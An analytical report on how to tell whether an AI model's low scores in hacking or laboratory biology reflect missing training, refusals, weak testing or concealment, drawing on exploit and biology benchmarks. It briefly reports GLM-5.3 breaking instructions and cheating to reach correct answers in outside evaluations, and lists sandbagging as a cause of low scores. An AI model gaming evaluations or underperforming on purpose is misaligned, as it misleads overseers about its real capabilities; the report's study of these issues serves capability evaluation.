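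Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic also runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second tier once. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks within two hours and Opus 4.6 solved 15. AISI tested Mythos Preview separately and also found an improvement over earlier models.

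The improvement is well documented, but the explanation for it relies on Anthropic's statement that it didn't explicitly train for hacking. That statement doesn't rule out using plenty of security writing in pretraining or including the repair of security flaws among the coding tasks. Anthropic's account doesn't include the pretraining mixture or a list of practice tasks, which would settle the question.

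The same figures show that a model can be strong at code and weak at hacking, at least for a while. Opus 4.6 was excellent at programming and good at finding flaws, yet Anthropic put its success rate at developing exploits unaided near zero. A developer could truthfully have described it that way in February, but the description would have been useless by April because of the next model.

Sudden jumps like this are expected when an attack needs many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance from 70% to 90% raises its chance of completing the exploit from about 3% to about 35%. In real attacks, the model can retry a failed step, so each failure matters less, but a moderate improvement in general skill can still turn a near-zero score into a high one. A low exploit score is therefore a poor guide to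 how much more training the model would need.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. According to its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and all the improvements came from post-training. The pretraining mixture therefore can't explain any difference between them. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation on a large modern model, although Z.ai changed more than one thing.

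The table uses scores from the model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between easy and hard tests, so the last column shows the factor by which the odds of success increased.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
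| ExploitGym (exploits within two hours) | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 4.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (harder command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |

GLM-5.3 became much better at both exploitation and coding, so security training doesn't explain the whole gain in exploitation, and the table alone can't separate better hacking from better coding. The improvement on CyberGym is about what one would expect from the coding results. The two exploit tests improved more than most of the others, though less than Terminal-Bench 3.0. ExploitBench measures partial progress rather than a pass rate, so its odds are a rough measure. Tests also differ in how sharply their scores respond to ability, as with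 the slopes in Epoch AI's index.

Z.ai's description of the training is ambiguous too. It advertises an "emergent cyber capability", and KrASIA quotes similar wording from the launch post, but the documentation says Z.ai added vulnerability-discovery data and environments to post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says more plainly that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

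Z.ai was surprised by how quickly the skill grew and that the model began to plan complete attacks instead of only spotting isolated flaws. The word "emergent" is defensible if it means that practice at finding flaws carried over to exploiting them, but misleading if it means that hacking skill arose from coding practice alone. Z.ai doesn't say how many security tasks there were or whether any rewarded the model for going beyond a crash, so even the narrower claim is hard to check.

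Other changes to post-training could have helped. Z.ai moved its coding environments towards tasks that have many dependent steps and might take an experienced engineer several days. A model that learns to keep long tasks on track should get better at long attacks, even without practising any.

The size of the ExploitBench gain is also somewhat uncertain. Z.ai's notes on that test describe only how it ran GLM-5.3. The 24.4% for GLM-5.2 matches the figure in UK AISI and CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3, so Z.ai may have compared its own result with one from a different set-up. Z.ai also credited GLM-5.3 with every capability it reached in any of three rounds, which is more generous than averaging the rounds. These differences could plausibly account for several points of the gain, but probably not thirty.

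Outside tests support a large improvement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model can build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* similarly reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations, so some correct answers may overstate its skill.

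XekRung is a cleaner example of what security training can do, though on a much smaller scale. Alibaba's lab trained Qwen3-8B on another 5 billion tokens of security text, then used supervised examples and reinforcement learning on security tasks. Its average on the security benchmarks rose from 72.0% to 81.0%, while its average on 35 general benchmarks slipped from 73.3% to 72.5%. General improvement can't explain that gain, so dedicated training adds something that a general model lacks. The result doesn't show which stage of training mattered most, or whether offensive skill would improve in the same way.

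Two months after GLM-5.2's release, the same base model had more than doubled its result on ExploitBench. For a reviewer, the speed of this change may be the most important fact about the two GLM models. Anyone with the weights, suitable tasks and enough computing power could try something similar. Correctly explaining why an open-weight model scores low on hacking therefore gives little assurance that its score will stay low.

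### Kimi K3: level in coding, behind in exploitation

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, helps distinguish coding ability from hacking ability. On Z.ai's model card, Kimi K3's general and coding scores are close to those of GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its exploitation scores are far lower.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
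| DeepSWE | 67.5% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 76.5% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 59.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| CyberGym | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, within six hours | 70 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

K3 and GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.2 by almost the same margins on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on ExploitBench K3 leads it by only 8 points and GLM-5.3 by 30. If K3's gain comes from better coding alone, coding accounts for about a quarter of GLM-5.3's gain on ExploitBench. The rest would come from the security tasks or something else Z.ai changed. This is a crude estimate, because K3 has a different base model and different training throughout. Size doesn't explain K3's lower ExploitBench score, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion.

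UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 directly. It did not achieve full code execution, ExploitBench's highest level, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven. The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

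K3's zero out of 41 is less unusual than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. When Anthropic published ExploitBench results in May, only Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution in the standard set-up. K3 therefore got the same result as nearly every model from that spring, including some that are excellent at coding.

The assessment estimates K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so a specific weakness in attacking browsers would look like a weakness in security as a whole. K3 also fell between GLM-5.2 and the leaders in the network attack, which gives the estimate some independent support, but that test used only one simulated network.

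Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a more favourable picture. K3 did well on short technical tasks, including some on browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. On FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, it made progress but solved nothing. Irregular concludes that K3 trails the best models more in keeping a long operation on course and finishing it than in basic security knowledge. If that's right, K3 might gain much more from practice on long attacks than from more security text in pretraining.

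The ExploitGym comparison also needs an adjustment, because much of the apparent difference in skill between GLM-5.3 and K3 is a difference in speed. Z.ai set its limits in hours and converted them to tokens using each model's usual speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. Within two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and K3 completed 36, a ratio of nearly three to one. But GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in that time, and K3 needed six hours to write as many. With six hours, K3 completed 70 tasks, so the ratio at roughly equal token counts is 1.5 to one.

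Whether K3 has a domain gap depends on the skill and on the comparison. Its CyberGym score is only a few points below those of GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its ExploitBench score is 22 points below GLM-5.3's and 44 below GPT-5.6 Sol's. K3 trails Opus 4.8 by only about 8 points on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% according to Z.ai's model card, but Opus 4.8 scored 58.0% on DeepSWE, well below K3. GLM-5.3 had practised security tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol may have too, so comparing K3 with them partly measures the effect of that practice. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores add little evidence, because all eight models on Z.ai's card scored between 81% and 89%.

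K3 probably has a real but moderate gap in exploit development. The evidence doesn't show one in finding flaws.

### The distillation hypothesis

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness in offensive security may come from learning largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive security work, so those outputs would contain few good examples of it.

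The first step of this argument is an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. Neither the government assessment nor Irregular's contains evidence about K3's training data.

According to The Decoder, the government results support the hypothesis because testers had to switch off the US models' safeguards to measure their full hacking skill. That shows how hard it would be to collect answers that show this skill through a public service, but not that Moonshot collected the other answers.

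K3 scores well on coding and poorly on exploitation, roughly as the hypothesis predicts. But its scores would look much the same if Moonshot had used no teacher, trained K3 heavily on coding and paid little attention to security. Irregular's results fit the hypothesis less well, because K3 could handle short tasks in browser exploitation and memory corruption, where a blocked teacher should have given little help.

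GLM-5.2 has a similar profile. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, but it did poorly on ExploitBench. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may also be a product of distillation, though this allegation is unproven too. If so, GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can fill much of the resulting gap with its own security tasks. Otherwise, GLM-5.2 shows that the same profile can arise without distillation, which makes K3's scores weaker evidence of distillation.

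### Lags in months

Another way to look for a gap is to check whether open-weight models trail closed ones by more in security than in general ability. The lag is the time since the best closed models reached the open model's score. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a general score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind.

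| What the tests measured | Models or period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Security (AISI) | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Published October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Security (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Security (Epoch AI) | Published October 2026 | 6–7 months |
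| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | Published September 2026 | about 7 months |

AISI's range covers two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated networks. On the 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

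In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases Epoch's security figure on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Cyber ECI. The general lag is four months, so open-weight models seem to trail by an extra two or three months in security.

That is too little to establish a gap. The general figure is an average for January to May, before GLM-5.3 existed. Lags in months are also sensitive to jumps at the frontier, and AISI observed some of its largest ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model that scores just below the new level is matched with an older closed model, so a few points can add months to its lag. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2's lag was no longer than the general one. The lag was about seven months in furniture assembly, which tests visual and spatial reasoning, so a lag this long isn't unique to security.

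The 2025 figures suggest a bigger difference, with lags of 6 to 10 months in security and about 3 months in general ability. But the figures came from two organisations that used different tests and methods, and the security lag has since shortened.

These lags track whichever open model is best at the time, so they can't confirm a developer's explanation for any one model. Epoch's October figure is for GLM-5.3, which was trained on security tasks. K3 scores lower, so its lag would presumably be longer.

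### Holding hacking skill down on purpose

A developer can also try to create a gap deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported notable gains over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. It also said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them without reducing its other abilities.

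The Decoder summarised this as Anthropic deliberately throttling the model's cyber skill, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Anthropic's announcement describes an experiment and doesn't say how well it worked. It says Opus 4.7 is less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but that would probably be true without the experiment, because Opus 4.7 is less capable in general. Measuring the effect would require comparing versions of Opus 4.7 trained with and without the attempted reduction.

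Whatever Anthropic did, Opus 4.7 kept considerable hacking skill. Cheng, Lucas and their colleagues tested Claude models on twelve attacks against smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Only Mythos Preview succeeded at all twelve, but Opus 4.7 was the only other model to succeed at one of the hardest. The test was small and covered one kind of hacking, and it showed no sign that Opus 4.7 had fallen behind its predecessors.

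The experiment is in tension with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, published nine days earlier. If hacking skill follows from better coding, reasoning and autonomy, then it should be difficult to lower without harming them. The results from GLM-5.3 and K3 suggest this is more feasible for exploit development, where models with similar coding scores differ widely, than for finding flaws, where they differ less.

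Reflection AI made a similar choice earlier in training, by keeping malware and exploits out of Beam's pretraining data. In cases like these, a low hacking score could be an intended result of training. If so, a developer who attributed the score only to a focus on code and mathematics would omit an important cause.

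## Wet-lab biology: knowledge, practical know-how and the lack of automatic checks

Recent test scores show little sign that training on code and mathematics leaves models weak in practical laboratory biology. Such a gap would be most expected there, because laboratory work is further from programming than hacking is and mostly lacks automatic checks. But leading models now beat human experts at answering questions about laboratory work, and where a strong model's biology score does look low, missing training isn't the only plausible cause.

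### Why laboratory skill is hard to train

Laboratory workers could write down some of their tacit knowledge, such as what usually causes a particular odd result, but they seldom do. Ho and Berg distinguish this from somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing the work. A model that only gives advice doesn't need that skill, although the person following the advice does. The model does need to know what usually goes wrong and why, and it can learn that from pretraining only if somebody wrote it down.

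Lab feedback is also slow. A program can often grade a coding attempt within minutes, but growing cells takes days. Reflection AI's Beam made over 100 million practice attempts in four weeks. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments at a time, each lasting two days, would finish 14,000 in the same period. The results would be unreliable rewards too, because a good plan can fail through a contaminated sample or a handling mistake.

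A developer can avoid the wait for lab results by training on questions that experts have already answered, or by having another model grade the responses. Neither method tests whether the advice would work. Some parts of biology allow quick checks, as in ABC-Bench's tasks on DNA design and laboratory robots, but these are the parts closest to programming.

Difficulty reading images can also lower a model's biology scores. Biologists judge many experiments by eye, and most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test need an image. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on FigQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from biology papers. Grok 4 scored 29% and the later Grok 4.20 scored 66%, compared with 77% for people. xAI attributes the improvement to multimodal training (training on images as well as text). If that's right, Grok 4's low score came mostly from trouble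 reading figures, not from a lack of biology in its training.

However, xAI gives no ablation to support its explanation, and the model improved in other ways at the same time. Grok 4.20 scored 67% on CloningScenarios, which has multi-step questions about genetic cloning, up from Grok 4's 45%. (xAI describes this result as below the human baseline, but its own table lists that baseline as 60%.) The score on the Virology Capabilities Test barely changed, from 55% to 54%, so whatever helped Grok 4.20 read published figures didn't make it noticeably better at troubleshooting virology.

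### Recall

Recall of facts is the easiest part of biology to test, and developers' models do differ in it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 12 commercial models 3,773 questions in biology and chemistry, each with four options. They took the questions from two collections of science questions and from Chinese college entrance exams. To estimate each model's ability, they used a version of item response theory that allows for guessing:

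p = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(θ − δ),

where θ is again the model's ability and δ the question's difficulty. Even a hopeless model gets a quarter of the answers right, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 62.5%. Jin and colleagues set the average ability across the models to zero. The table shows six of the 12.

| Model | Biology, correct | Chemistry, correct | Biology ability | Chemistry ability |
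|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | +1.59 | +1.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% | +1.04 | +0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% | +0.77 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | +0.82 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | −0.37 | +1.11 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that whether a model is stronger in biology or chemistry depends on its family, but the pattern is weaker than that suggests. All three DeepSeek models had higher ability in biology, while three of the four Claude models had higher ability in chemistry. However, one of those three, Claude 3 Haiku, had almost equal abilities in the two subjects, and the Claude family's balance reversed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Three of the four GPT models were stronger in biology and one in chemistry.

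Opus 4.8 comes closest to being a strong general model that is weak in biology. It scored below DeepSeek V3, a much older model, on biology but well above it on chemistry. But Opus 4.8 often gave empty replies, which Jin and colleagues counted as wrong answers. In a separate test of conversations that gradually pressed for hazardous help, it returned no text in 79% of turns. Jin and colleagues think a filter between the model and the user removed the replies.

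If the filter also blocked biology questions, blocking about 7% of them at random would be enough to lower the score of a model with Opus 4.5's accuracy from 84.7% to 78.4%. A filter aimed more at biology than at chemistry would also be consistent with the rise in the chemistry score. So Opus 4.8's low biology score is only weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

These questions are also a poor measure of laboratory skill. Jin and colleagues classify 3,469 of the 3,773 as prerequisite science, the general knowledge behind more hazardous work. Only 304 concern specific hazards, 265 of them in chemistry and 39 in biology. Textbook biology is also among the last things that a code-heavy pretraining mixture would displace.

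Kimi K3 trailed other leading models at developing exploits but is near the top in biology recall, so weakness in one of these skills is a poor reason to expect weakness in the other.

### Troubleshooting and experimental design

Working out why an experiment failed is closer to what a person in a laboratory needs. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI switched off its biology filter for the tests, and SecureBio ran four sets of questions on the later checkpoint. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its later tests of the next model.

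| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting work on viruses | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on selected pathogens | 64.7% | no figure in the summary |
| World-Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge, in free-form answers | 53.2% | about 68% |

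The GPT-5.5 checkpoint outscored every human expert who took the virology and molecular biology tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do this in virology. The experts often answered only some of the questions, so their scores and the model's didn't always cover the same ones. Still, the model scored far above a typical expert. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

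The model beat the experts but is still unreliable, because it got nearly half of the virology questions wrong. Both OpenAI models are also excellent at programming, so a model can be strong in both code and laboratory troubleshooting. The scores don't show whether OpenAI trained the models on laboratory problems or whether general ability and wide reading were enough.

Results on World-Class Bio hint that a model's biology skills don't always improve with its other abilities. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). But the two older models refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left the refusals out of their scores. If they refused the harder questions, their scores are too high. GPT-5.5's score is also uncertain, because SecureBio later put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of it on this test, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored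 about 59%. Either the model or the set-up must have changed after the first assessment.

Experimental design is even harder to score, because there may be many good plans and no answer key. SecureBio had three biologists question the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for about 22 hours in total. When one biologist described a set of samples and a research aim, the later checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. But on another occasion it misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until the expert pointed it out. SecureBio found GPT-5.6 Sol impressive too, but thought it still needed human input because of its limited judgement.

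Conversations like these can reveal weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss. But they don't produce a score that a reviewer could compare across models, so they can't establish how far a model's ability differs from what its general scores predict. The lack of a score would also make it hard for a developer to turn them into practice tasks.

SecureBio also runs a public dashboard of its results, covering models from nine companies over more than three years. It highlights two findings, that frontier models have outscored the human experts and that scores are still rising. Neither finding points to a model that is strong in general but weak in biology.

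### Where coding skill helps

Within biology, training on code should help models most with operating laboratory software, and they do very well at it. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on ABC-Bench and compared them with human experts who had training in biology and at least two years of Python experience. The experts, who had up to five hours for each task, scored an average of 33% at designing DNA fragments and 20% at programming the laboratory robot.

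Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on the robot task in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks for designing fragments, but it refused more than half of the attempts, and Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the score. Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it didn't refuse. The experts lost marks for both programming and biology mistakes, so some of the models' lead probably comes from writing better code.

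Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the positions of the materials. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. Its most common errors were wrong equipment names and wrong commands for the robot's gripper. Each time, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model fixed the problem in one try. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

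The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept running the script until the errors stopped. The kit came with instructions, the robot handled the liquids, and the software reported mistakes at once, which removed most of what makes laboratory work hard to learn from text. A model trained mainly on code could do well on this task with only modest knowledge of biology.

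The models did worst on the task about screening DNA orders for safety, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues infer that models are good at applying documented techniques and weaker at making conceptual leaps. That's plausible, but it rests on one task, which several models refused almost entirely. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training later set a new record on the task, so part of the weakness may have been temporary.

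Coding errors can also lower a biology score. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint reasoned well about biology on ABC-Bench but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. When human experts made that kind of mistake, Liu and colleagues corrected it before scoring. If the models had no such help, the benchmark slightly understates their ability relative to people. These mistakes are also hard to explain by training data alone, because even a model with plenty of coding practice can lose marks this way.

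SecureBio cautions that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what someone would need to obtain and use a dangerous pathogen. A good score on it is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no gap in troubleshooting or design.

### Two profiles from xAI

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a model with strong biology and weaker hacking. xAI named biology as its area of greatest concern. Without safeguards, Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. It scored 47% on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. In security, it solved 43% of Cybench's challenges, and outside testers found that it was still worse than a human professional at carrying out complete attacks.

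This profile compares Grok 4 with people, so it isn't evidence of a domain gap. According to Ho and Berg, leading models had outscored the experts on most public biology tests by mid-2025, so Grok 4's profile may have been ordinary for its time. The version in xAI's consumer app scored 71% on the same virology questions, 11 percentage points more than the version for software developers, which shows how much the set-up can affect a result.

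A year later, xAI put much more emphasis on coding and engineering. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), reinforcement learning on agent tasks covered office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and optimising low-level code for AI chips. Biology isn't on the list, although the supervised examples included science. The table compares Grok 4.6 with its predecessor at the same reasoning-effort setting.

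| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 1.9 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 79.0% | 79.7% | 1.0 |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | 35.2% | 39.8% | 1.2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% | 1.1 |
| LAB-Bench (practical laboratory questions) | 71.1% | 80.7% | 1.7 |
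| ProtocolQA (finding the main mistake in a protocol) | 87.0% | 79.6% | 0.6 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 90.9% | 90.0% | 0.9 |

Coding improved clearly, while the four changes in biology roughly cancel out, as one would expect if practice in coding and engineering did little for biology. Grok 4.6's predicted biology score rose with its general ability, but its actual scores stayed about the same on average. A domain gap could widen this way without anyone noticing, because 67.4% in virology does not look weak on its own.

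The evidence is thin, however. Scores rose as much on LAB-Bench as on coding but fell on ProtocolQA, which tests a similar skill, so the average masks either a lot of noise or some real differences between skills. The biology questions with the highest scores also left little room for improvement. xAI ran these biology tests itself, and its virology scores may not be comparable with SecureBio's.

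### From test scores to the bench

Even a model that answers laboratory questions better than experts may not help a beginner much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to do laboratory tasks resembling the steps of a virus genetics project, with or without help from AI models. The group with AI did somewhat better overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results were compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) also found no significant improvement in a much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

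In both trials, wrong answers from the AI sometimes delayed participants, and many participants lacked the basic skills to use good advice. An expert might notice that an answer looked wrong or ask a better follow-up question. Much of the gap between test scores and bench results therefore comes from the user's limited skills, so a disappointing trial doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge.

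These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might help more. Ho and Berg also point out that laboratory trials may exaggerate the benefit if the tasks are too simple or the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. Trials may also understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker would.

The trials give reviewers a reason not to read too much into small differences between biology scores. If models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners no clear advantage in the lab, a five-point gap between two such models is unlikely to make much practical difference.

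### Does training emphasis cause a gap?

SecureBio, Jin and colleagues, and xAI all tested finished models, so their results can't show whether an emphasis on code and mathematics in training causes a weakness in biology. *Deep Ignorance* isolated the effect of training data, but only the effect of deliberate filtering on knowledge.

The developer's explanation therefore rests mostly on inference. Laboratory know-how is rare in text, developers can't easily reward it, and experiments on small models show that practice in mathematics and code doesn't reliably improve other skills. Together these points make a gap plausible, particularly in troubleshooting and reading images, but they don't establish how large it would be in a frontier model. It may not be large, since the OpenAI models combine very strong coding with the best virology scores SecureBio had recorded.

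To test this directly, researchers could give two copies of one base model the same amount of post-training, one on mathematics and code alone and the other partly on laboratory troubleshooting. They would then compare the copies on new questions, scoring recall, troubleshooting, design and software separately. If the copies differed only in troubleshooting, the choice of post-training tasks would be the likely cause. If both also did badly at recall, it would make more sense to investigate pretraining.

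## Telling a training gap from refusal, weak testing or concealment

A reviewer of a finished model can seldom order a second training run with a different mix of tasks, so the developer's explanation usually rests on indirect evidence. Written out, it is an argument with five premises:

1. The model's hazard score is below a fair prediction from its general ability.
2. Its training contained little of the field.
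3. Its training in other fields did not carry over.
4. The test drew out the best performance the model can give.
5. No other cause accounts for the shortfall.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 59%.

### The weak point of each premise

A fair prediction (premise 1) depends on the benchmarks used to measure general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to have a large hacking gap only when the prediction was based on its developer's flattering comparison, so sometimes there is no shortfall to explain.

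A model may lose much of its training text on a subject without getting noticeably worse at it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores and no such cut, after both were trained to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. They differ in other ways, so something else may have made up for the lost text. Even so, a developer needs to show more than a cut in biology text to establish that a model should score lower on biology.

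Often, the developer's only evidence for premise 3, that other training did not carry over, is the low score itself. This is circular because the premise is meant to explain that score. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in coding and reasoning, so a reviewer can't assume that training in coding leaves hacking skill unchanged.

No test can prove that it has shown the most a model can do (premise 4). *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between possessing a capability and exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt for translating French words might tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. Because somebody may later find a better prompt, a test score is only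 a lower bound on what the model can do.

Premise 5 can fail even when missing training is part of the cause, because several causes can act at once. Suppose a model's predicted score is 60%, its actual score is 45%, and it refused 20% of the questions. It correctly answered 56% of the questions it didn't refuse. If it would have done equally well on the refused questions, refusals account for about 11 of the 15 missing points, leaving about 4 that missing training could explain. If it could have answered all the refused questions correctly, it would have scored 65%, and there would be no shortfall.

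### Signs of other causes

The table lists the main rival causes. Serving errors are faults in how the testers run the model, such as wrong settings or damage from compressing its parameters.

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Declined, evasive or empty answers, mostly on sensitive questions | Count them separately and retest without safeguards |
| Small token budget | Attempts end at the limit, and the score is still rising there | Raise the budget |
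| Poor tools | Failed commands and timeouts, on harmless tasks too | Try another set of tools |
| Missing image input | Failures mainly on questions with images | Score text-only questions separately |
| Serving errors | Scores below the published ones on ordinary tests | Repeat a published result |
| Sandbagging | Possibly none in the answers | Train the model further on the field |

Some of these checks make scores less precise. For example, only 107 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are text-only, and a score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

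#### Refusals

Refusals can prevent a test from measuring skill. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish its hacking benchmark. In the same evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks.

If SaferAI had counted refusals as failures, Opus 4.7 would have looked nearly incapable of hacking. Someone might then have attributed this to Anthropic's experiment with reducing the model's cyber skills during training. That explanation would have been plausible but could have been entirely wrong, since Opus 4.7 did well on attacks against smart contracts in Anthropic's tests.

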